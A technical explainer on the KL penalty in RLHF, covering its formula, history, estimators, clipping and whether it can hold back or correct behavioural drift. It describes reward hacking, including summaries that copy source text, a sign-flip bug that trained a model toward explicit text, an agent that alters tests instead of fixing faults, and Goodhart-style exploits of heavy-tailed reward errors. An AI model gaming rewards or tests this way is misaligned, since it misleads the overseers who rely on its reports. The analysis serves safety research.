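# The KL penalty in RLHF: how firmly it holds a language model to its original behaviour, and whether small updates can correct drift

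## What RLHF is, what the KL penalty adds, and the argument about drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it to teach qualities that are hard to define with a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. They apply it after a model has learned to write, and most versions penalise the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved. Some people who work on AI safety value the penalty as a safeguard. Others argue that it limits the size of each change but doesn't ensure good behaviour, and that this limit may also make it hard to correct a model that has drifted.

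### From raw text to reinforcement learning

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, it samples one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The model then writes fluently, but it continues text rather than answering questions.

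Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with human-written responses, and the model learns to respond like an assistant. Demonstrations provide examples of good responses but little information about which of two plausible responses people would prefer. Developers therefore also collect comparisons, in which a labeller sees several responses to one prompt and picks the best. They use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single score, higher for the responses that labellers tend to pick.

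During reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of this procedure at OpenAI on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They collected at most 60,000 human comparisons per task and trained the policy on two million sampled responses, so nearly all of the feedback came from the reward model rather than directly from people.

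The reward model's score is a proxy reward, since it only approximates what the developers want. The same experiments show how the score can differ from what they want. On two summarising tasks, the trained models copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on one task and 98% on the other, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers in a hurry were checking for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that the developers did not want.

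### Measuring and pricing the distance

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. It averages, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution P, the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) × ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In an invented example, a prompt allows only two responses, an honest one and a flattering one. The original model gives the honest response with probability 0.9 and the flattering one with probability 0.1. After training, the policy gives each with probability 0.5. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.511 nats.

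KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the reference first, the same pair gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.368 nats. RLHF normally puts the policy first, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reverse KL. In this order, the divergence is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference almost never gives. It is much smaller when the policy stops giving responses that the reference gives. If the policy dropped the flattering response altogether, the divergence would be only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, whereas in the other order it would be infinite.

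There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code samples responses from the policy, computes the probability each model assigns to them, and averages the difference between the log probabilities.

The reference model is the frozen model from which the code measures this divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the SFT model as the common choice; Lambert adds that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. With a reference in place, training seeks the policy that maximises

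expected reward − β × KL(policy || reference)

averaged over the prompts. In many implementations the reward arrives once, at the end of a response, while the penalty accrues token by token.

The coefficient β sets how much the expected reward must rise to offset each nat of divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reward model gives the flattering response 1 and the honest response 0. Moving from the reference model's 10% flattery to 50% raises the expected reward by 0.4 and adds a penalty of 0.511 × β. At β = 0.1, the result is a net gain of 0.349. At β = 1, it is a net loss of 0.111, and training would settle at a lower rate of flattery. The objective sets no hard limit on divergence. The best policy for a given β has an exact formula, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β).

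How strongly a given β restrains the model also depends on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs and used β = 0.03 for one summarising task and 0.1 for the other. With those values, one standard deviation of reward offsets the penalty for an average divergence of 33 nats and 10 nats respectively. For other tasks they instead set a target divergence of 6 nats for vividly descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing, over continuations of about 24 tokens. A controller adjusted β by at most 2% at a time, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below.

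### Why developers added the penalty

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system pursues a reward but is penalised for departing from some prior behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate melodies and text codes for molecules. (Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, mistakenly lists this work under dialogue agents.) For the melodies, the researchers trained a network on existing tunes, froze a copy of it, and then used reinforcement learning to teach the network rules of music theory while penalising it for diverging from the frozen copy. Earlier attempts at such training had overwritten what a network had learned from data, which was a serious loss when the rewards were hand-written and incomplete. The rules of music theory, for example, don't fully capture what makes a tune pleasing.

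*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) extended the KL penalty to dialogue. Its chatbots learned from a fixed record of conversations and could not try out new replies during training. Algorithms trained this way tend to overrate replies on which they have no data. Penalising divergence from a pretrained model favoured realistic replies. It also kept some variety in them, which mattered because dialogue models were known to collapse into a few stock phrases.

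Ziegler and colleagues brought the KL penalty into RLHF to preserve variety and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores were valid. In the writing tasks, labellers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model trained for positive sentiment produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

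RLHF with a KL penalty does not guarantee alignment, as an accident in the same project shows. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty term, and the net effect was to keep pulling the model towards natural language while training it to produce text that would get the lowest ratings. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model came to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The penalty kept this text fluent, as it was designed to do.

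A participant in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes the same distinction, from intuition rather than measurement. In this participant's view, the penalty works sentence by sentence and stops a model from producing gibberish, but has little effect on its longer plans, so a model may reason its way to reward hacking in well-written paragraphs. The original poster is more hopeful, and thinks that training methods that shift probability only a little at a time make wild, unforeseen solutions less likely, though not impossible.

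There is also a safety argument for the penalty. In the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader responds to the suggestion that developers should capture what they care about more accurately and then optimise that. The reader doubts that feedback on complex matters, such as whether a model tells the truth, will ever be good enough, and so sees staying close to existing data as an important protection against optimising bad feedback. This argument is reasonable, but the penalty protects only to the extent that the existing data, or the behaviour of the model trained on it, is acceptable.

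The penalty is also less widely used than it was. Lambert still describes it as the most popular form of restraint in RLHF as of 2026, but many recipes for reasoning models omit it. Those recipes take their reward from an automatic check of the answer, which leaves less room for exploiting a learned reward model. Lambert reports that the penalty is also disappearing from the training of agents that use tools. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes have no reference model. In a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert helped to write, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set β to zero. An argument about the weakness of the penalty doesn't apply to models trained without it.

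### The argument about drift

Where the penalty is in force, the argument that it may hinder repair runs as follows.

1. The penalty makes large departures from the reference model expensive, so a round of training moves the policy only a small distance.
2. Developers go on training, with new data and new rewards, and over many rounds the model's behaviour drifts away from the original, whether or not anyone intended it.
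3. When they notice, they respond with a corrective update, that is, training meant to restore the old behaviour. The same penalty applies, so the correction is small as well.
4. Small corrections may be too weak to bring the model back.

A forum commenter made the second step of the argument in September 2026, comparing the penalty to quantilization. In this older AI safety proposal, a system picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a trusted source would take, instead of searching for the single best one. A penalty against a pretrained model similarly allows a limited amount of optimisation, starting from behaviour known to be fairly safe. The commenter thinks the field adopted this safeguard by accident, because outputs stopped making sense without the penalty, and could lose it just as casually. If each stage of training measures divergence only from the previous stage's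 model, repeated small divergences can take a model further and further from the original while its outputs still make sense. The commenter gives a reason to expect drift but does not claim that corrections fail, so the third and fourth steps need separate support.

In RLHF, reward moves the model, while the KL penalty pulls it towards whichever model serves as the reference, whether or not that model behaves well. Some statements of the argument about drift wrongly describe the penalty as moving the model, in small steps, towards or away from good behaviour. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* states that the reward, the reference model, the type of penalty and its strength together define the target distribution of training. Changing the reference model therefore changes where the penalty pulls, even if its strength, β, stays the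 same.

In the two-response example, suppose the drifted model flatters half the time, and a corrective update gives a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for flattery. A full return to 90% honesty raises the expected reward by 0.4. If the reference is the original model, the KL penalty discourages drift and helps the correction, because the return removes the drifted model's penalty of 0.511 × β. If the reference is the drifted model, the penalty hinders the correction, because the return adds a penalty of 0.368 × β. At β = 1, the full return raises the reward minus the penalty by 0.911 in the first case and 0.032 in the second, where training would stop short of a full return. At β = 0.1, the figures are 0.451 and 0.363, so the choice of reference matters much less because the penalty scales with β.

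The first step of the argument conflates a limit on each update with a penalty on distance from a fixed reference model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, limits each update by clipping how much it can gain from changing probabilities, measured from the policy just before that update. According to the opening post of *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a later method, GRPO, inherits this clipping and separately adds a KL penalty against a reference model. Clipping slows the policy down but doesn't limit how far it can move over a thousand updates. The KL penalty doesn't cap individual updates, but it is always measured from the same reference, so it counts the total distance even when the policy got there in small steps.

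If the KL penalty kept every corrective update small, it also kept every update that caused the drift small, yet the model still drifted. Something must therefore have made drift easier than correction. A reference reset, in which developers replace the reference with a newer version of the policy, could explain this, because the penalty would then pull the model towards its drifted behaviour instead of its original behaviour. Another possible explanation is a reward that pushed towards the bad behaviour harder, or for longer, than the corrective reward pushes back. The behaviour may also be easier to learn than to unlearn, but that depends on how networks learn and can't be determined from the penalty's formula.

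## How far one penalised update can move a model

One update here means a whole round of training against one frozen reference model, made up of hundreds or thousands of gradient steps. In each step, the training code scores a batch of responses and adjusts the network slightly. If the round ran until the objective stopped improving, the penalty's formula would determine where the model ended up. That could be close to the reference or very far from it, depending on β and the size of the rewards.

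### The policy that training aims for

Write π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model and r(y) for the reward of response y. For a single prompt, training maximises the expected reward minus β × KL(π || π_ref). Lambert, in *Regularization*, derives the best policy by first dividing this objective by −β, which turns it into a quantity to minimise:

average over y drawn from π of [ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ]

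Now define a new distribution, the reference model reweighted by reward:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Substituting π\* into the quantity to minimise gives KL(π || π\*) − ln Z. The term ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*.

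This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the weight of new evidence to get a posterior belief. Korbak and colleagues made the comparison exact, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) summarises their result as showing that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from a version of the pretrained model updated on the reward. β controls the strength of that update, which becomes infinite without a penalty.

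The Bayesian reading gives the penalty a better justification than the need to prevent garbled text, but it doesn't determine what β should be. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the evidence arises sets how much weight the evidence gets. In RLHF, a developer picks β, and the reward model's mistakes count as evidence just as much as its sound judgements do.

Dividing the formula for one response, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z and leaves a simple rule about log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

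ln[π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = ln[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

Training shifts the log-odds between two responses by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Drift usually involves a kind of response, such as flattery, that can take countless forms. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) extends the rule to kinds of response by splitting the total divergence into the divergence between their frequencies and the average divergence within each kind. If all flattering responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's mix of them, because changing it would not increase the reward, and flattery as a whole follows the same rule as a single response. If their rewards differ, the highest-scoring forms increase the most, and flattery as a whole increases more than it would if every form earned the average reward.

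The same paper divides the objective by the scale of the rewards, which shows that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### A rare behaviour at different values of β

Suppose the reference model shows some unwanted behaviour in 0.1% of its responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives that behaviour 0.5 more than the alternatives. The rule gives these end points:

| β | Shift in log-odds | Frequency after training | KL divergence from the reference |
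|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.0002 nats |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.02 nats |
| 0.1 | 5 | 13% | 0.51 nats |
| 0.05 | 10 | 96% | 6.43 nats |
| 0.02 | 25 | nearly 100% | 6.91 nats |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a behaviour that appears in one response out of eight into the model's normal behaviour. At a β of about 0.072, it appears in half of responses. The claim that a penalised update changes a model "only slightly" therefore can't be assessed without knowing both β and the size of the rewards.

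The last row also shows that the penalty has a ceiling. The penalty for adopting a behaviour completely is the logarithm of one over its original probability, which is 6.91 nats for a behaviour at 0.1% and 13.8 nats for one at one in a million. In this example, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer only doubles the penalty. The penalty becomes infinite only for responses to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero, and language models give almost every response a nonzero probability.

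The same arithmetic applies to a correction. If the model that shows the behaviour 96% of the time becomes the reference for a corrective round, with β still at 0.05 and a reward gap of 0.5 against the behaviour, the log-odds fall by 10 and the frequency returns to 0.1%. If the original model stays as the reference, the drifted policy does not appear in the formula, so training that reaches the optimum gives the same result from any starting point.

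Many runs, whether they cause drift or correct it, stop before they reach the formula's end point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that stopping a run at a chosen divergence restrains the model even without a penalty. A run also cannot reinforce behaviour that it never samples. *Tmax* (2026), the recipe for terminal agents that Lambert helped to write, uses 8 prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt for 500 steps, or 128,000 responses in total. Behaviour that starts out in 0.1% of responses would appear about 128 times even if it never became more common. Behaviour that starts out in one response in a million would probably not appear at all, although the formula would raise it to 2.2% at β = 0.05.

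### Why the first steps meet almost no resistance

Whether training moves the model further depends on how much reward and penalty one more small step would add. At the reference model, the penalty's gradient is zero. For policies close to the reference, *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) approximates the KL divergence as half the variance of the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. Variance grows with the square of a change, so a change one tenth as large produces about one hundredth of the divergence.

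At β = 0.1, doubling the rare behaviour's frequency from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the expected reward by 0.0005 and adds a penalty of about 0.00004, so the gain is thirteen times the penalty. As the behaviour becomes more common, each further increase of the same size adds a larger penalty, which matches the added reward only when the frequency reaches 13%.

A one-dimensional example shows the whole path. Imagine that a single number describes how flattering a response is, and that the reference model's responses follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on 0 with a variance of 1. Training can slide the curve along without changing its width. If the centre moves to m, the divergence is exactly m²/2. Let the reward rise by 0.2 for each unit of flattery, and let β be 0.05. Training then maximises

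0.2m − 0.05 × m²/2

When the policy is m units from the reference model, the net push towards more flattery is 0.2 − 0.05m. At m = 0 the push is the full 0.2. The penalty cancels a quarter of it at m = 1 and all of it at m = 4, where the policy settles at a divergence of 8 nats. Letting the curve change shape would make no difference, because the formula for the optimal policy gives the same bell curve centred on 4.

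Half of the trained model's responses now lie beyond a point that the reference model exceeds in about three of every 100,000 responses. The penalty still limited the shift, because without it the centre would keep moving for as long as training lasted. A fixed reference limits drift but doesn't prevent it, and the limit grows with the ratio of reward to β. Halving β to 0.025 would double the distance to 8 units and quadruple the divergence to 32 nats.

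### Fixed and adaptive β

Developers can choose β directly, or they can choose a target divergence and have a controller adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller for some of their tasks. It changed β by at most 2% at a time, so it needed about 35 adjustments to double β. According to Lambert, runs with different random seeds end up at about the same divergence under such a controller, which makes them easier to compare.

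This kind of controller limits distance more directly than a fixed β, but it also loosens the penalty when a model stays close to the reference. Even a weak reward would tend to push the model out to the target distance, because β would keep falling until the model reached it. Lambert reports that developers who keep the penalty have since gone back to small fixed values of β. TRL, a widely used training library, no longer includes its adaptive controller, and the open-instruct library uses a fixed β of 0.05.

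A fixed β is hard to interpret when the algorithm rescales the rewards. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The usual version then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the gap between right and wrong grows from 1 to about 3. This makes the same β about a third as strong relative to the original reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the average without dividing, so its β applies to rewards on their original scale.

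### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training code computes a number called the loss and uses its gradient to adjust the network so that the loss falls. RLHF with PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing the loss, whereas GRPO, as Lambert describes, adds it directly to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, justifies this as a convenience, because the penalty then doesn't complicate the comparison of rewards within a group.

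Whether the KL penalty is in the loss or the reward also affects the gradient. A policy update changes the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. When the penalty is in the loss, the gradient includes the change in log-ratios but leaves out the change in frequencies. Putting the penalty in the reward treats the log-ratios as fixed scores and makes responses with a high penalty rarer. Whether either method gives the right gradient depends on the formula used to estimate the divergence.

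Two estimators of the KL divergence are common. Let w be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The K1 estimator is −ln w, and the K3 estimator is w − 1 − ln w. Both give the correct divergence on average. In the example of the honest and the flattering response, the reference model splits 90% to 10% and the policy 50% to 50%. K1 is then −0.59 for the honest response and 1.61 for the flattering one, while K3 is 0.21 for the honest response and 0.81 for the flattering one. Both average 0.511 nats, but many developers prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample.

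*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares the gradients. In the two-response example, a correct penalty at β = 1 pushes the log-odds of flattery down with a gradient of magnitude 0.549. The table lists the average gradient calculated for each combination in this example, alongside what the researchers observed when they trained language models.

| Estimator and placement | Average pull against flattery | Result in training |
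|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.549 | stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.149 | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | stable, with lower scores |

On average, K1 in the loss does not pull the policy toward the reference model. It only adds noise, so the penalty does not work at any value of β. K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a response half the time and the policy gives it 1% of the time. A correct penalty would make the response more common, but K3 in the reward makes it rarer, with about ten times the force. This happens because K3 is never negative, so it lowers the reward even for responses the policy gives too rarely. K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, has the gradient of the opposite KL divergence, with the reference model first,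 computed token by token.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With the K1 estimator in the loss, Qwen became unstable at the two higher values and Llama at every value except 0.1. With four updates per batch of responses instead of one, Qwen's training collapsed at every β. With the K3 estimator in the reward, both models collapsed at every β. The two stable combinations were K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, and K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its average advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%. Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives a correct gradient, and those runs beat K3 in the loss too.

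Raising β lowered the scores in the stable combinations, so these experiments favour a penalty that is correct but small. They used two models of moderate size and measured only whether answers were right, not whether the models stayed honest or harmless. Still, they show that β alone does not reliably indicate how strongly the penalty held the model to its original behaviour in a given run.

Other groups have found ways to correct the gradient when the penalty is in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a third estimator, K2, which is half the square of ln w, gives the wrong value for the divergence but the correct gradient when used in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) takes the value from K3 and the gradient from K2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps K3 and multiplies it by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that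 produced it. According to its developers, without this correction, tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model receive very large weights, and the resulting noise gradually degrades the model's output.

### A limit on each step

PPO's clipping limits how far an update can move the policy from the one that produced the current batch. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write this limit as a mask on the gradient in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. With the common setting of 0.2, a token being reinforced stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as probable as when it was sampled. A token at 0.1% can thus rise to roughly 0.12% before the next batch. If the rare behaviour depends on a single token, that token needs about 38 batches at this pace to reach 96%, and a 500-step run is many times longer than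 that.

In the Gaussian example, small steps add up to a large divergence. Suppose each gradient step moves the centre by the net push, so that the first step covers 0.2 units and later ones less. No two successive policies differ by more than 0.02 nats, yet the centre passes the halfway point on the fourteenth step and eventually settles 8 nats from the reference model. Without the penalty, every step would be 0.02 nats, and after 100 steps the policy would be 200 nats from the reference model.

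Limiting the size of each update does have some effect on how far the model moves in total. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that PPO's implicit penalty for moving away from a recent policy makes divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly. But the penalty slows the correction of drift as much as the drift itself.

Qi and colleagues replace the ratio in PPO's mask with an estimate of how far the probabilities themselves have moved, because a rare token's ratio can change a lot while the model's overall output barely changes. *Tmax* uses this method, called DPPO, with a threshold of 0.1. This lets a token with a probability of 80% rise to 90%, and one at 0.1% rise to about 10%. PPO would let them rise to 96% and 0.12%. Small learning rates make such a large rise unlikely in one step, but DPPO's limit is much looser for rare tokens, which is where an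 unwanted behaviour would begin.

Neither kind of mask pulls a token's probability back once it has passed the threshold. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) makes this criticism of DPPO and proposes a method that weakens changes leading away from the sampling policy and strengthens those leading back. The sampling policy is only a recent version of the model being trained, so the method does not pull the model back towards the original.

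Some papers use "KL penalty" for a term that limits the size of each update. In its controlled experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives its GRPO baseline a penalty with β = 0.04, measured from the policy that generated the current responses. Those experiments train models from scratch, so there is no earlier model to serve as a reference. Removing the penalty made training collapse when rewards were sparse. This result supports limiting the size of each update, but it is not evidence about whether a fixed reference preserves good behaviour.

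### Which published recipes keep the penalty

KL coefficients of 0.05 and above were common in earlier RLHF. *REBEL* (2024) used 0.05 for summarisation, and *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Recent recipes for training reasoning that keep the penalty tend to use a far lower coefficient. *Euston* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model against sycophancy in mathematics, uses 0.001. The paper describes this as low, so it treats its test of the model's general abilities as essential. *Target Policy Optimization* also uses 0.001 when it trains a language model on school mathematics.

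Longer responses account for part of the difference, since divergence adds up over tokens. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning that diverges by 0.01 nats per token accumulates 100 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty would be 5, which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer could offset. At β = 0.001 it would be 0.1. But the same small β also applies to behaviour that depends on only a few words. When β is 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.01 is enough to raise the unwanted behaviour from 0.1% to 96%. A reward model or a flawed automatic check could easily be wrong by that much.

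*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for long chains of reasoning, removes the KL penalty on the grounds that a model trained this way can diverge significantly from where it started, so the restriction is unnecessary. *GLM-5* (2026) also removes the penalty in its reasoning stage but keeps PPO-style clipping, with limits of 0.2 downwards and 0.28 upwards. (The β of 2 in its formula bounds the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, rather than setting a KL penalty.) After all the reinforcement learning, a final stage trains the model to match earlier checkpoints, to recover skills eroded by training on one objective after another.

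Lambert says that recipes for training agents, such as *Tmax*, drop the KL penalty because the tasks are long. Over dozens of turns, small mismatches between the policy that generates the actions and the policy being trained destabilise a run before distance from the original model becomes a problem. Developers can still measure the KL divergence without penalising it. Lambert shows one such run on OLMo-2-7B, with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0, in which the divergence rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs.

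Direct comparisons find little benefit from the penalty in mathematics. *AGPO* (2026) tried penalty coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% of one standard problem set at the first attempt. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty from GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and average accuracy over five benchmarks went from 53.4% to 54.0%. These differences are too small to be a strong reason for keeping or removing the penalty, but in *AGPO* performance without it fell noticeably when training went on for hundreds of steps.

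The penalty has mattered more in other experiments. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training collapsed easily without it and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports a similar effect at β = 0.005 when training ran well behind the model that generated the responses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and its developers found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

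All of these comparisons measure the penalty's effect on accuracy and training stability. A β of 0.0001 can stabilise training while barely limiting how far a model's behaviour can change, so good results on these measures are weak evidence of safety.

The recipes also come from academic groups and from developers who release their models' weights. Developers of current closed models disclose little about the β, reference model or estimator they use. The coefficients that Ziegler and colleagues published for GPT-2 do not show how OpenAI trains its models now. Without those details, an outsider cannot work out how far a round of training could move a particular commercial model, or whether a penalty restrains it at all.

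## Why a small divergence can hide a large change in behaviour

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of responses, regardless of what happens when a person reads them or a computer executes them. If the reference model is equally likely to delete a file and to print it, the penalty is the same whichever act training makes more common by a given amount. A limit on divergence therefore protects people only from harmful changes that require large shifts in probability, and many require only small ones.

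### The divergence of two harmful changes

Suppose the reference model commits some harmful act in one response per million, and training raises that to 1%. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

The harmful act is now 10,000 times as common. In a service that answers ten million requests a day, it would go from ten occurrences a day to 100,000. Yet the divergence is smaller than the 0.105 nats in the earlier two-response example, where the policy stopped giving a flattering response that the reference model gave 10% of the time. The divergence is small because the harmful act's log-ratio of 9.2 is weighted by the 1% of responses that contain the act.

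Although the change adds little divergence, not every small error in the reward would cause it. By the log-odds rule, training settles at 1% only if the reward model scores the act 9.2 × β higher than the alternatives, which is 0.46 at β = 0.05. But a developer who watched only the total divergence would probably miss the change, because it would add little to totals like the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

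Now take an agent that writes 10,000 tokens while repairing a program. At one point it either fixes the fault or alters the test that exposes the fault. The reference model alters the test 1% of the time and the trained policy 99% of the time. Otherwise the policy writes exactly what the reference model would write after the same decision. The divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

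The other tokens add nothing, so the average is 0.00045 nats per token. A harmless change of style can produce a much larger divergence. If the reference model chose between two spellings with equal probability on 100 separate occasions, and the policy picked one of them 99% of the time, the divergence would be about 64 nats.

A limit on total divergence only loosely bounds how common a rare act can become. Under a limit of 10 nats, an act that starts at one in a million responses can reach 76% of them. The limit guarantees that an act stays below 1% only if its original probability was lower than one in 10^436. Language models rarely give a probability that low to a fluent sentence that states a bad decision, though they do to long strings of gibberish.

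The same arithmetic applies to correcting drift. If the model that commits the harmful act in 1% of responses becomes the reference, returning to one in a million has a divergence of only 0.010 nats. Switching the agent's decision back has a divergence of 4.5 nats, the same as the original switch. A tight limit on divergence doesn't by itself prevent either correction.

### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

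In these examples the reward model's error has a fixed, moderate size. Occasional enormous errors cause a worse problem, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses mathematically. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The proxy reward U is the sum of the true utility V, which is what the developers want, and an error X. The outcome depends on how quickly very high values become rare. Let T(x) be the probability that a quantity exceeds x. The quantity is heavy-tailed if T(x) eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve, meaning that e^(ax) × T(x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive a. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The bell curve is light-tailed, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

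If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed on the reference model's responses, a policy can get a very large average reward with almost no KL divergence from that model. The following construction takes the reference model's average reward to be zero.

1. Choose a reward threshold t and a number c smaller than t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, multiplying each one's probability by the same factor, and scale the rest down slightly.
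3. The average reward is now about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the responses each score at least t.
4. The divergence is at most roughly (c/t) × ln(1/T(t)).
5. Raise the threshold. With a heavy tail, ln(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero while the average reward stays at c or above.
6. Since c can be any number, the average reward can be as high as one likes and the divergence as low as one likes.

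An invented example with c = 10 shows the effect of the tail. The chance that a response from the reference model scores above x is 1/x³ (for x above 1) in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−x) in the light-tailed case. The construction raises the average reward from 1.5 to about 16.5 in the heavy-tailed case and from 1 to about 11 in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it in the new policy | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
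|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, a more efficient policy could reach the same average for 7.6 nats, but none could do it for less.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true utility, V, is light-tailed, its average can't move far from the reference model's average without a substantial divergence. So as the divergence vanishes, average true utility returns to the reference level, even while the proxy reward grows without limit. Such a policy is almost identical to the reference model, except that it occasionally produces a response that the reward model scores extremely highly. If that happened in 0.01% of responses, a tester who read 1,000 of them would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such response.

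The result carries over from distributions of reward to language models because appending a token always has the same effect on the text, and the reward depends only on the finished response. Next-token probabilities can therefore reproduce any reweighting of finished responses. The proof also requires the reward to have a finite average under the reference model and no upper limit, but it doesn't require error and utility to be independent.

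A larger β doesn't help. The formula for the optimal policy divides by Z, the reference model's average of exp(reward/β), and a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite for every β. The objective then has no maximum, so the formula doesn't describe where training ends.

But the proof only establishes that these policies exist, not that training would find them. In the first row of the table, the reference model scores above the threshold once in a billion responses, so a run that samples 128,000 responses would almost certainly never produce such a score unless the model first learned smaller exploits that led up to it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, in which case true utility might grow too.

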